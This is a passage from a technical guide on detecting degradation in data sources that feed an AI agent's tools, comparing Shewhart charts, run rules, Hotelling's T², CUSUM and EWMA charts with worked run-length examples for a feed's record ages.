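Coverage is the main limitation. If 2% of a source's records are wrong, 50 randomly chosen queries have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of missing all of them. Repeating the same 50 doesn't improve those odds unless the fault spreads, so it makes sense to keep some queries for continuity and replace the rest regularly.

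Teams can test their checks by planting bad data. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) did this with fabricated events, stale trends and responses with half their fields missing. Its initial checks caught all the obvious fakes but only 33% of a subtler group, which included events that had already ended. That rate rose after its developers added more checks.

### Single readings, averages and rates

Averaging makes small shifts easier to detect, as it did with the nine readings from the feed. The mean of n independent values has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the feed's daily means would have a standard deviation of 3/√24, or 0.61 minutes. The slip from 12 to 15 minutes is 4.9 times that, so a daily chart with three-sigma limits would almost certainly signal on the first full day. The hourly chart takes about 44 hours on average to signal the same shift (its ARL1). The daily chart also gives a false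 alarm only about once a year, compared with about every 15 days for the hourly chart.

A daily chart, however, responds more slowly to big failures than an hourly one. If the mean age jumped late one evening to 30 minutes, the hourly chart would almost certainly signal at the next reading, but the daily chart might not signal until the end of the following day. CUSUM and EWMA charts avoid much of this trade-off by combining hourly points as they arrive.

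Dividing by √n also exaggerates the benefit of averaging when readings depend on each other. If neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily as the hours get further apart, the sigma of the daily means is about 1.0 minute instead of 0.61. Estimating sigma directly from past daily means is safer.

For a share, such as the share of results that are truncated, the limits are p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the normal share and n is the number of calls in the hour. If 2% of results are normally truncated and an hour has 400 calls, the upper limit is 4.1%. The limits should widen in quiet hours, when n is smaller.

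This is unreliable for rare events. If one call in 1,000 normally returns a corrupted record, 400 calls will usually contain none. The formula puts the upper limit between two and three events, but three or more will occur by chance about once every five days, not once every 15 days as three-sigma limits suggest. A better chart plots the number of calls between events, which normally averages 1,000 and falls to 500 if the rate doubles. A single short gap is weak evidence of a change, since 10% of gaps are 100 calls or fewer even when nothing is wrong. Three such gaps in a row would happen by chance less than one time in 1,000.

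### Several linked measures

Some faults are visible only in how measures move together. Record count and response length normally rise and fall together, so a response with more records but less text is odd even if each number is ordinary. Hotelling's T² measures how unusual a combination is. For two measures, with z₁ and z₂ as their distances from the mean in sigma and r as their correlation,

T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

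If the two measures have a correlation of r = 0.9 and both are 1.5 sigma high, T² is 2.4. If the count is 1.5 sigma high and the length is 1.5 sigma low, T² is 45, far above the limit of 11.8 that gives the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart. This might happen if the source started dropping a long text field. Separate three-sigma charts would miss the change because each measure is only 1.5 sigma from its mean.

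T² uses only the latest readings, so it is poor at detecting small, lasting shifts. A multivariate EWMA (MEWMA) replaces each measure with a weighted average of its recent values and then computes the same kind of distance. An alarm from either chart doesn't identify the measure responsible, and tracking ten measures requires estimating ten variances and 45 correlations from the baseline. Both charts make most sense for a few closely linked measures from one source.

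### Changes in what the agent asks for

Any of these streams can move because the agent's requests have changed. In one Target run of 1,773 product pairs, the share with low scores was 13.0% for substitutes, 32.8% for related items, 38.5% for bundles and 28.4% overall. If substitutes fell from 26% of the pairs to 10%, the overall share would rise to about 31.8% even if quality within each type stayed the same, a shift of roughly three sigma if the pairs are independent.

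A new model can have a bigger effect. When Li and colleagues tried "vice_president" where the API expected "vp", the count fell from 28,417 to zero. A model update that made the agent prefer the longer term would look like a collapse of the source. In the same study, two models filled in, on every call, a parameter they couldn't possibly know, while five others never did.

Charting each type of request separately, or averaging the types with fixed weights, removes most of the effect of changes in the agent's mix of requests. Fixed queries remove more of the agent's influence because the agent doesn't write them. If the live streams shift but the fixed-query results don't, the agent's requests are the more likely cause. The requests can also be charted. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes tracking how often an agent uses each tool and how far the distribution of values it passes to each tool has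 shifted. If these measures jump in the same hour as record counts, the agent is worth checking first.

### Matching measures to faults

No set of measures catches every fault, and the hardest to catch is a wrong value that is as recent, complete and plausible as a right one. If a source starts assigning some prices to the wrong products, the ages, counts and lengths stay the same, and so does the overall distribution of prices. Detecting the error requires comparing the prices with an outside reference.

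| Degradation | Measure that should move |
|---|---|
| All records get older | Mean record age |
| A small share of records comes from a stale cache | High percentile of record age |
| Fields go missing or get default values | Share missing or default, for each field |
| The source leaves out rows | Record count, especially on fixed queries |
| Responses outgrow the harness's cap | Length before the cut; share truncated |
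| The source starts to ignore a filter | Record count on fixed queries |
| A unit or format changes | PSI or Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the values |
| Records keep their number but lose text | T² or MEWMA of count and length |
| Search results get less relevant | Judge's scores; overlap with saved results |
| Documents disappear from the collection | Known-answer queries about those documents |
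| Retrieved text changes topic or language | Embedding distance; PSI of the language mix |
| The agent asks for different things (not a fault in the source) | Distribution of tool parameters, while fixed-query results stay the same |
| Plausible wrong values | None, unless a known-answer query or a second source covers them |

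## Shewhart charts and the Western Electric run rules

The oldest way to decide when a measure has moved is the Shewhart chart, the chart with three-sigma limits described earlier. It detects large shifts within a few readings but can take days to detect small ones. Engineers at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, therefore added rules that flag certain patterns of readings. With those rules, the chart detects a one-sigma shift about five times faster but gives about four times as many false alarms.

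### The three-sigma chart

The example feed has limits of 3 and 21 minutes. If its hourly means follow a normal distribution, each has a 0.00135 chance of being above 21 and the same chance of being below 3, which together give the ARL0 of about 370 hours.

The time to detect a real shift comes from the same calculation. Suppose the mean rises by one sigma, to 15 minutes. The upper limit is now two sigma above the mean, so each reading has a 0.0228 chance of passing it. The lower limit is four sigma away and has almost no effect. ARL1 is therefore 1/0.0228, or 44 hours. If the mean rises by only half a sigma, to 13.5 minutes, the chance per reading falls to 0.0064 and the average wait is 155 hours, or six and a half days. Larger shifts take much less time to detect. *Two Alternatives to the Shewhart X Control Chart* (Klein, 2000) includes a table that gives 6.3 readings for a two-sigma shift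 and 2.0 for a three-sigma shift.

The waits vary a lot around these averages. After a one-sigma shift, about half are 30 hours or shorter, but one in ten is longer than 100 hours. False alarms are just as irregular. An unchanged feed has a 6% chance of triggering one in its first 24 hours, so an early false alarm doesn't mean the limits are wrong.

Since staleness only raises the mean age, a team could drop the lower limit. That would double ARL0 to about 740 hours and leave the 44-hour detection time unchanged. The lower limit can still be useful because a sudden fall in record ages may mean the source has started stamping old records with the current time.

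### The Western Electric rules

Western Electric published its rules in a 1956 handbook, so that everyone who looked at a chart would interpret it the same way. There are four basic rules, and each looks at one side of the centre line at a time:

| Rule | Signals when | Levels for the feed (minutes) | Result on the nine readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | One point is beyond three sigma | Above 21 or below 3 | No signal; the highest is 17 |
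| Two of three | Two of three consecutive points are beyond two sigma on the same side | Above 18 or below 6 | No signal; none is above 18 |
| Four of five | Four of five consecutive points are beyond one sigma on the same side | Above 15 or below 9 | No signal; at most three in any five are above 15 |
| Eight in a row | Eight consecutive points are on the same side of the mean | Above 12 or below 12 | Signal at hour 8 |

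The four-of-five rule narrowly missed signalling at hour 6, because the fifth reading was exactly 15 minutes, which is on the one-sigma line rather than beyond it. Had the reading been 15.1, the rule would have signalled two hours before the eight-in-a-row rule did.

### What the extra rules cost

Run rules use overlapping sets of points, so the formula ARL0 = 1/α does not apply to them. Champ and Woodall (1987) solved this in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* by using a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

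One of Klein's charts is simple enough to show the method. It signals when two consecutive points fall beyond the same limit. Let p be the chance that a point falls above the upper limit, and also the chance that it falls below the lower one. Let A be the expected number of further points when the last point was inside the limits, and B the expected number when the last point was outside. Then

A = 1 + (1 − 2p)A + 2pB

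B = 1 + (1 − 2p)A + pB.

In both equations, the 1 counts the next point. The second equation has pB instead of 2pB because a second point beyond the same limit ends the wait. Solving the pair gives A = (1 + p)/(2p²). For an ARL0 of 370, p must be 0.0374, which puts the limits at 1.78 sigma. The method is the same for the Western Electric rules, but the chain needs many more states to record, for example, which of the last four points were beyond one sigma.

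For independent, normally distributed readings, it gives these averages:

| Rules in use | ARL0 (hours) | ARL1 for a one-sigma shift (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma alone | 370 | 44 |
| Three-sigma and two of three | 225 | 20 |
| Three-sigma and four of five | 166 | 13 |
| Three-sigma and eight in a row | 153 | 15 |
| All four | 92 | 9 |

With all four rules, the feed's chart gives a false alarm about every four days instead of every 15. Part of the faster detection comes from signalling more often. A chart with no run rules and limits narrowed to 2.55 sigma also has an ARL0 of 92, and it detects a one-sigma shift in about 16 hours. The run-rule patterns account for the rest of the improvement, from 16 hours to 9.

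Other charts balance detection speed against false alarms better for small shifts. Klein cites an EWMA with an ARL0 of 370 that detects a one-sigma shift in 10 readings, and a CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate does about as well. Klein's proposed charts are easier to apply by hand but slower. For the same shift, the two-in-a-row chart with limits at 1.78 sigma has an ARL1 of 26, and a version that needs two of three points beyond 1.93 sigma has an ARL1 of 23. Both have an ARL0 of 370, but neither can signal on a single reading, however extreme. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that more efficient run rules than Western Electric's exist, but practitioners mostly keep using the old ones.

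An ARL0 of 92 isn't always a problem. Klein describes an industrial team that found the three extra rules awkward to run and replaced them with a single rule, two points in a row beyond 1.5 sigma. The new rule gave about as many false alarms, and the team did not report them as a problem. Someone who looks after one feed could probably tolerate a false alarm every four days, but a team with hundreds of streams could not.

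For a single hourly stream, the three-sigma and eight-in-a-row rules are a reasonable pair. The four-of-five rule does slightly better on both measures in the table, but it depends on a good estimate of sigma, while the eight-in-a-row rule needs only the centre line. If the baseline gave a sigma of 4 minutes instead of 3, the one-sigma line would move from 15 to 16 and the four-of-five rule would become less sensitive, but the eight-in-a-row rule would still signal at hour 8.

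### Nelson's rules and the detection of trends

In 1984 the statistician Lloyd Nelson published a set of eight tests that many statistics packages still offer. Four of them are close to Western Electric's, but Nelson's test for a run on one side of the mean needs nine points. SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* explains that nine points make a false signal about as likely as with the three-sigma test. For the feed, using nine points instead of eight alongside the three-sigma rule seems worthwhile, because it raises ARL0 from 153 to 217 hours and only increases the time to detect a one-sigma shift from 15 hours to 17.

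The other four tests look for different patterns:

- Six points in a row steadily rise or steadily fall.
- Fourteen points in a row alternate up and down.
- Fifteen points in a row are within one sigma of the mean.
- Eight points in a row are all more than one sigma from the mean, with some on each side.

Some of these patterns could help diagnose a data source. If a feed switches between a fresh copy of a database and a stale one, the data's age, measured hourly, may cluster above and below the mean with few readings near it. Fifteen readings close to the mean may only show that an unusually noisy baseline period made sigma too large.

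According to SAS, each test gives a false signal less than five times in a thousand, but the false signals add up when a team uses all eight. Minitab's *Variables Control Charts*, a white paper on the company's statistical software, describes simulations its statisticians ran to decide which tests to keep. Adding the nine-in-a-row test to the three-sigma test cut the average time to detect a half-sigma shift from 154 points to 57. The statisticians kept only those two tests for charts of single readings.

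They left out the test for six points in a row rising or falling, which added little sensitivity to drifts in the mean once the other two tests were in use. Davis and Woodall had found in 1988 that this kind of rule detects trends poorly.

Suppose the feed's mean age rises by 0.3 minutes an hour, or a tenth of a sigma. The difference between two consecutive readings has a standard deviation of √2 sigma, about 14 times the hourly rise. Each reading is therefore higher than the last only 53% of the time, compared with 50% without drift, and a single dip breaks the run of increases that the trend rule needs. By the time the mean reaches 18 minutes, after 20 hours, the three-sigma or nine-in-a-row rule has probably signalled, because both compare readings with the baseline, but the trend rule probably hasn't.

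### How clinical laboratories choose rules

Clinical laboratories have the same kind of problem as the team with the feed, because an analyser can slowly lose accuracy while each patient's result still looks plausible. To check the analyser, staff regularly measure control samples whose values they know, much as a harness sends known-answer queries. They often interpret the results with the Westgard rules, which the clinical chemist James Westgard adapted from the Western Electric rules.

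In the classic version, one measurement more than two standard deviations from the mean is only a warning to look more closely. Staff reject the batch if they then find a stronger pattern, such as one measurement beyond three standard deviations, two in a row beyond two standard deviations on the same side, four in a row beyond one standard deviation, or ten in a row on one side of the mean. Another rule covers two measurements in the same batch that differ by more than four standard deviations, which suggests the analyser has become less precise.

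Looking for patterns only after a warning saves work but can delay detection. None of the nine readings from the feed is above 18 minutes, so a team that waited for a two-sigma reading would not have looked yet. After a one-sigma shift, a two-sigma reading occurs about once every six hours on average.

Laboratories also choose rules according to how much error they can tolerate. If an analyser's normal variation is very small compared with the largest medically acceptable error, the three-sigma rule alone may be enough. If the margin is smaller, laboratories add run rules and measure more control samples. Zwetsloot and colleagues give similar advice for industry, saying that limits can be wider if a process stays well within its specification.

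A team could do the same with its feed if it knew what its users need. If answers start to get worse only when the mean age reaches 30 minutes, six sigma above normal, the three-sigma rule will give plenty of warning of a gradual decline. If they start to get worse at 18 minutes, the team needs run rules or a more sensitive chart.

### The dispute over run length

The run lengths in this section assume independent, normally distributed readings from a process that changes only once, in a sudden shift. Statisticians disagree about how much these figures should matter in practice. William Woodall and his co-authors use them to design and compare charts. The consultant Donald Wheeler regards the three-sigma chart as a practical guide to when it is worth searching for causes, and thinks it needs no assumed distribution.

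Wheeler's best argument is that the calculation is circular. In *Shewhart and the Probability Approach*, Wheeler and Neave (2015) point out that data follow a fixed distribution only if the process behind them is stable, and the chart is supposed to test that stability. Shewhart chose three sigma because it worked economically, not because of a normal-distribution calculation. Wheeler and Neave also quote the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who thought it wrong to attach any particular probability to a false signal because no real process is perfectly steady. On this view, the 370-hour figure does not apply to any real feed.

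Wheeler also argues that the shape of the distribution matters less than people think. He writes in Quality Digest (2015) that no distribution with a single mound has more than 1.9% of its values beyond three sigma. When software sets limits by fitting a distribution to the data, the most extreme readings largely determine the fit, and those readings may be the signals the team wants to find.

Zwetsloot and colleagues, who include Woodall, reasonably object that Wheeler's figure covers only readings from an unchanged process, so it leaves out how well the chart detects changes. A false alarm rate of 1.9% is also less reassuring than it sounds, since it would mean about one false alarm every 53 readings, or every two days on an hourly feed, compared with every 15 days at 0.27%.

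Fixed three-sigma limits work much worse on the previous section's chart of calls between corrupted records. The gaps normally average 1,000 calls with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so the limits are −2,000 and 4,000. No gap can fall below the lower limit, and in normal conditions about 1.8% of gaps exceed the upper one and cause false alarms. If the rate of corruption doubles, the average gap falls to 500 calls and only 0.03% of gaps exceed the upper limit, so the chart signals less often when the source gets worse.

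A run rule can make this chart usable if the centre line is the median, about 693 calls. After the corruption rate doubles, 75% of gaps are shorter than the median, and a run of eight such gaps takes about 36 gaps to appear on average. Using the mean would cause more false alarms because 63% of gaps are below it even when nothing is wrong.

Averaging reduces the effect of skew. In Minitab's simulations with one strongly skewed distribution, the three-sigma test gave false alarms on 2.06% of single readings but only 0.77% of averages of five. Each of the feed's hourly means covers many records, so the means are probably close enough to normal for the figure of 370 to be a useful approximation.

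Dependence between readings is a bigger problem. Minitab found that when the correlation between neighbouring readings was 0.4 or more, false alarms became so common that the chart was meaningless. Wheeler and Neave, however, call the requirement that readings be independent "completely wrong".

Some of this disagreement arises because people estimate sigma differently. Minitab uses the average difference between neighbouring readings, which underestimates sigma when those readings are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the limits would sit about 2.1 true standard deviations from the mean, and roughly one reading in 30 would fall outside them by chance. Using the standard deviation of a long, stable baseline avoids that error, but runs on one side of the mean will still be more common than the run-length table implies.

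The two sides agree on several points. Zwetsloot and colleagues also think a team should not assume a normal distribution while it is still studying its baseline, and that the assumption is only sometimes a useful approximation in later monitoring. Neither side favors transforming data to look normal before charting them. Khakifirooz, Tercero-Gómez and Woodall (2021) warn in *The role of the normal distribution in statistical process monitoring* that this can hide outliers that need investigation. Woodall's side also has reservations about run length. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that it is most useful when a process stops at each signal, and that many comparisons wrongly assume the shift happens as soon as monitoring starts.

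A team that has never charted its inputs should probably start with the three-sigma rule and add run rules only when something looks suspicious. Wheeler recommends this in SPC for Excel's *Two Questions I Asked Dr. Wheeler* (2024), where he says that the three-sigma rule is often enough because there are so many signals to find. He tells students to keep the run rules in their "hip pockets". This works well when someone who knows the source studies its chart, but it doesn't specify when a harness should send an alert about a chart that nobody is looking at. For automatic alerts, a team needs at least a rough ARL0, and it can check the calculated figure by running its chosen rules on past data from when the source was working normally.

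## CUSUM and EWMA charts

Run rules help a chart detect shifts sooner by giving it more ways to signal, but they also increase false alarms. The CUSUM and the EWMA avoid much of that increase by reducing a stream's recent history to one number and comparing it with a limit. With common settings, either chart detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 readings, while the three-sigma chart takes 44 and gives slightly more false alarms. Both are easy to automate because the harness only has to store one or two numbers per stream.

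### Page's cumulative sum

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the CUSUM in 1954. Let z be a reading's distance from the baseline mean in sigma, which for the feed is (x − 12)/3. The chart keeps two sums, and both start at zero:

C⁺ₙ = max(0, C⁺ₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

C⁻ₙ = max(0, C⁻ₙ₋₁ − zₙ − k)

High readings raise C⁺ and low readings raise C⁻. The chart signals when either sum passes the limit h. Each step subtracts the allowance k, so ordinary scatter tends to bring both sums back to zero. Without the floor at zero, a week of good readings would build up a large negative sum, which a later shift would have to cancel before the chart could signal.

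Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. On the feed, that makes the allowance 1.5 minutes and the limit 15 minutes, so the upper sum simply adds up how far each reading is above 13.5:

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age (minutes) | 14 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Minus 13.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
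| Upper sum (minutes) | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| Upper sum (sigma) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.67 | 3.83 | 4.67 | 5.83 |

This CUSUM chart signals at hour 9, one hour after the eight-in-a-row rule. But its ARL0 is 465 hours, compared with only 153 hours for that rule and the three-sigma rule used together.

The sum also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the time of the first reading after its last zero. Suppose the three readings before hour 1 were 11, 14 and 10. The sum would have been 0, 0.5 and 0, so the estimate is hour 1, and someone can look for a deployment or configuration change around then. The estimate can be wrong. If the reading at hour 3 had been 10, the sum would have returned to zero and the estimate would have been hour 4 or later.

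*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, also estimates the new mean by adding three terms: the old mean, the allowance, and the cumulative sum divided by the number of readings since that sum was last zero. For the feed, this is 12 + 1.5 + 17.5/9, or 15.4 minutes. The estimate probably tends to be a little high, because a chart is most likely to signal just after a few high readings.

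### Why k is half the shift

The CUSUM comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Under one, the feed's mean is still 12 minutes. Under the other, it has moved up by δ sigma. If the readings are normal, the logarithm of how much more likely a reading is under the second explanation than the first is

ln(f₁/f₀) = δ(z − δ/2).

These logarithms add up over independent readings. A reading is evidence for a slip from 12 to 15 minutes only if it is above the midpoint, 13.5, which is why k = δ/2. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the same logarithms until the total is strong enough evidence for one explanation. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) show that the CUSUM is this sum, reset to zero whenever it goes negative.

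For a one-sigma shift, δ is 1 and the upper sum equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the readings since the last restart. The final value of 5.83 means the nine readings are about 340 times as likely with a mean of 15 as with a mean of 12. The chance of a false alarm is not 1 in 340, because the chart can signal every hour.

The choice of k is also a compromise. Ignoring the floor, the sum changes by an average of −k per reading before a shift and δ − k after it. If k is close to zero, the sum can rise by chance, so the chart needs a high limit. If k is close to δ, the sum hardly rises after a real shift.

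### What the CUSUM is optimal for

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a chart by its worst-case delay, meaning the delay given the worst possible time for the change and the worst possible readings before it (reviewed in *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). He proved that the CUSUM comes close to the minimum worst-case delay when ARL0 is large. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, Moustakides (1986) proved that the CUSUM achieves this minimum exactly for every ARL0.

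According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), the theorem requires independent readings that follow one distribution before the change and another after it, and the chart's designer must know both distributions. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is therefore optimal for a sudden shift in the mean from 12 to 15 minutes, provided that the feed's readings are normal with a standard deviation of 3. Another chart may do better if the mean moves to 13 or 25 minutes, or if it rises gradually.

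Readings from real feeds are often not independent. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes how T. L. Lai extended the theory in 1998 to dependent readings, for which his CUSUM is nearly rather than exactly optimal. But Lai's CUSUM has to compare each reading with what the earlier readings predict. In an example from Bourazas, an ordinary CUSUM designed for an ARL0 of 200 had an actual ARL0 of 38 when neighbouring readings had a correlation of 0.5.

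Bourazas's summary of Moustakides's result is slightly too strong. It says that the CUSUM has the shortest ARL1 of any chart with the same ARL0, but ARL1 usually assumes that the shift is present from the first reading and that the sum starts at zero. Lucas and Crosier showed in 1982 that starting both sums at h/2 cuts ARL1 for a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430. This head start doesn't improve the worst case, because it has worn off by the time a later shift arrives. It is useful just after someone has repaired a source, when there is a fair chance that the repair failed.

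### Roberts's weighted average

S. W. Roberts described the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart in 1959. Each new value is part new reading and part old average:

Eₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Eₙ₋₁, with E₀ = the baseline mean.

With λ = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. The ten latest readings have about 89% of the total weight. With λ = 1, the chart plots the readings themselves and becomes a Shewhart chart.

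The limits depend on how much E varies when nothing has changed. For independent readings, the variance of E is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which gives limits of

mean ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁿ]).

The term in square brackets narrows the limits at the start but soon approaches 1, so many charts leave it out. With λ = 0.2, the square root of λ/(2 − λ) is 1/3, and the feed's EWMA has a standard deviation of 1 minute, the same as a plain average of nine readings. With L = 2.96, the limits are 9.04 and 14.96 minutes.

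| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age (minutes) | 14 | 16 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| EWMA (minutes) | 12.4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 14.8 | 15.3 |

The EWMA passes its upper limit at hour 9, the same hour as the CUSUM, and would also do so with the narrower starting limits. It is easier to read than a CUSUM because its value is an estimate of the feed's current mean, in minutes.

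The best λ depends on the size of the shift. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives run lengths for a wide range of settings. At an ARL0 of 500, the best λ is about 0.05 for a half-sigma shift, 0.12 to 0.15 for one sigma and 0.36 for two. With the usual λ of 0.2, detection takes only slightly longer than with the best λ for a one-sigma shift (10.5 readings on average instead of 10.2), but much longer for a half-sigma shift (42 instead of 29).

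More complicated versions of the EWMA chart apply the smoothing two or three times. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) concludes that these aren't worth the effort, because you can easily find an ordinary EWMA that detects shifts faster once the chart has been running for a while.

### Detection times and Siegmund's approximation

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the charts for independent, normal readings. The last four columns are the average number of readings to detect a shift of each size:

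| Chart | ARL0 | 0.5 sigma | 1 sigma | 2 sigma | 3 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.94 | 465 | 40 | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.96 | 370 | 58 | 12.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

On the hourly feed, the CUSUM takes about a day and a half to detect a half-sigma shift, and the three-sigma chart takes six and a half days. This comparison slightly favours the three-sigma chart because its ARL0 is lower. With its limits widened to give an ARL0 of 500, the three-sigma chart takes 55 readings to detect a one-sigma shift. The EWMA with λ = 0.4 has the same ARL0 as the original three-sigma chart and is at least as fast for every shift in the table.

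Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA run lengths, and suggested that a team already using one should use it throughout.

A team can estimate a CUSUM's run length without special software. David Siegmund's approximation for one of the two sums is

ARL0 ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots its boundaries, and the 1.166 corrects for this. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166 and the formula gives an ARL0 of 938 for each sum. Either of the chart's two sums can give a false alarm, so the combined ARL0 follows from 1/ARL0 = 1/ARL0⁺ + 1/ARL0⁻. The result is 469, less than 1% above the exact value of 465. As with the three-sigma chart, watching only the upper side doubles ARL0, here to about 930 hours.

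Replacing k with k − δ in the same formula gives ARL1. For a one-sigma shift, the result is 10.3 readings (the exact value is 10.4). When the shift equals k, the formula becomes 0/0, but its limit is b². For a half-sigma shift, the limit is 38.0 readings, which matches the table.

The formula can also be used to calculate how much a poorly chosen k delays detection. For an upper sum alone, with h set to give an ARL0 of 500 for each k, a one-sigma shift takes on average 9.1 readings to detect with k = 0.5, 10.4 with k = 0.25 and 12.2 with k = 1. Guessing the shift size wrong by a factor of two therefore adds a fairly small delay.

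Raising h reduces false alarms with little added delay in detection. RDocumentation's *xcusum.arl*, a help page for statistical software, lists an ARL0 of 168 and an ARL1 of 8.4 for h = 4. Raising h to 5 multiplies ARL0 by almost three and delays detection of a one-sigma shift by only two hours. By Siegmund's formula, raising h to 6 has about the same effect again, which matters most to a team with many streams.

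The four Western Electric run rules together have an ARL0 of 92 and detect a one-sigma shift in about 9 readings. A CUSUM with h = 3.4 has about the same ARL0 and detects the same shift in about 7. On the nine readings from the feed, it would signal at hour 6, when the sum reaches 3.67. If the team would rather keep the run rules' detection time of 9 hours, it can raise h to about 4.4, which would reduce false alarms from about one every four days to about one every 11 days.

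CUSUM's gain is bigger against the simpler pair of three-sigma and nine-in-a-row rules. That pair has an ARL0 of 217 and takes 17 hours to detect a one-sigma shift. A CUSUM with the same ARL0 takes about 9 hours.

These figures depend on a good estimate of sigma. If the team estimates the feed's sigma as 2.7 minutes when it is actually 3, the CUSUM's ARL0 falls from 465 hours to about 195. A three-sigma chart's ARL0 falls by a similar proportion. One remedy is to widen the limits. In an example with 100 baseline readings, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* raises an EWMA's L from 2.94 to 3.38 so that ARL0 is at least 465 with 90% probability. The feed's baseline of two to four weeks has at least 336 readings, so its limits should need less widening.

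### Slow ramps

The run lengths so far are for a sudden step, but many sources get worse gradually. A feed's records might get older by a few seconds every hour as a table grows and its refresh job takes longer. The optimality theorem doesn't cover this case, because the distribution keeps changing after the drift begins. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) is one attempt to extend the theory to such cases.

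Several statisticians have computed run lengths for ramps. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon did this in 1991 for charts that all had an ARL0 of 465. The statistician Sven Knoth reproduces their figures in the documentation of an R package: Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, lists the EWMA results, and a companion page, *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, lists the others. The last three columns here are average hours to an alarm:

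| Ramp (sigma per hour) | Rise in the feed's mean age per day | Three-sigma type, limits at 3.07 sigma | With a four-of-five rule | EWMA, λ = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 minutes | 96 | 73 | 54 |
| 0.03 | 2.3 minutes | 44 | 34 | 26 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 minutes | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 1 | 72 minutes | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The EWMA chart's advantage over the Shewhart chart is largest for slow ramps and disappears for very fast ones. For the slowest ramp in the table, the EWMA chart signals after a little over two days on average, compared with four for the Shewhart chart.

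A slower ramp takes longer to detect but has usually done less harm by then. When the EWMA signals, the feed's mean age has reached about 15.9 minutes with a ramp of 0.1 sigma per hour, but only about 13.6 minutes with a ramp of 0.01 sigma per hour. The corresponding figures for the chart without run rules are 17.7 and 14.9 minutes.

CUSUMs perform about as well as EWMAs on ramps. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* gives results that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for one-sided charts with an ARL0 of about 1,730. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 took 62 hours to detect a ramp of 0.01 sigma per hour, and an EWMA with λ = 0.11 took 59. At 0.1 sigma per hour, they took 14.7 and 13.9 hours.

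Reducing k to 0.25 cut the CUSUM's detection time on the slower ramp from 62 hours to 57 and added less than an hour on the faster one. On an even slower ramp of 0.001 sigma per hour, it cut the time from 275 hours to 231. A smaller k helps on slow ramps because the sum does not tend to climb until the mean has risen by k. At 0.01 sigma per hour, that takes 50 hours with k = 0.5 and 25 hours with k = 0.25. A team that mainly expects slow decline should probably choose a smaller k, or a smaller λ, than the usual defaults.

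Because of the same delay, the last zero often falls a day or more after a ramp begins, so anyone looking for the cause should search further back than that.

All of these times are for a fixed baseline, and a baseline that moves with the stream can absorb a slow ramp completely.

### Large shifts and an EWMA on the wrong side

An EWMA can be slow to detect a shift if it is on the opposite side of the mean when the shift begins. Suppose the feed has been unusually fresh for a day and its EWMA has fallen to 9.1 minutes, just above the lower limit. If the mean age then jumps, the EWMA first has to climb back to the old mean of 12 minutes.

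Lucas and Saccucci measured this effect using an EWMA with λ = 0.133 and an ARL0 of 465. From its normal starting point, it detected a one-sigma shift in 10.1 readings, slightly faster than the matching CUSUM's 10.4. When it started at or near the opposite limit, it took 13.3. For a three-sigma shift, the same change in starting point raised the detection time from 2.6 readings to 4.2. The CUSUM doesn't have this problem because its upper sum can't go below zero, so its normal start is already its worst case. Moustakides's theorem is about the worst case, so the EWMA's small lead from a normal start doesn't contradict it. Lucas and Saccucci consider the EWMA's worst case highly unlikely, and it adds only two or three hours on an hourly stream.

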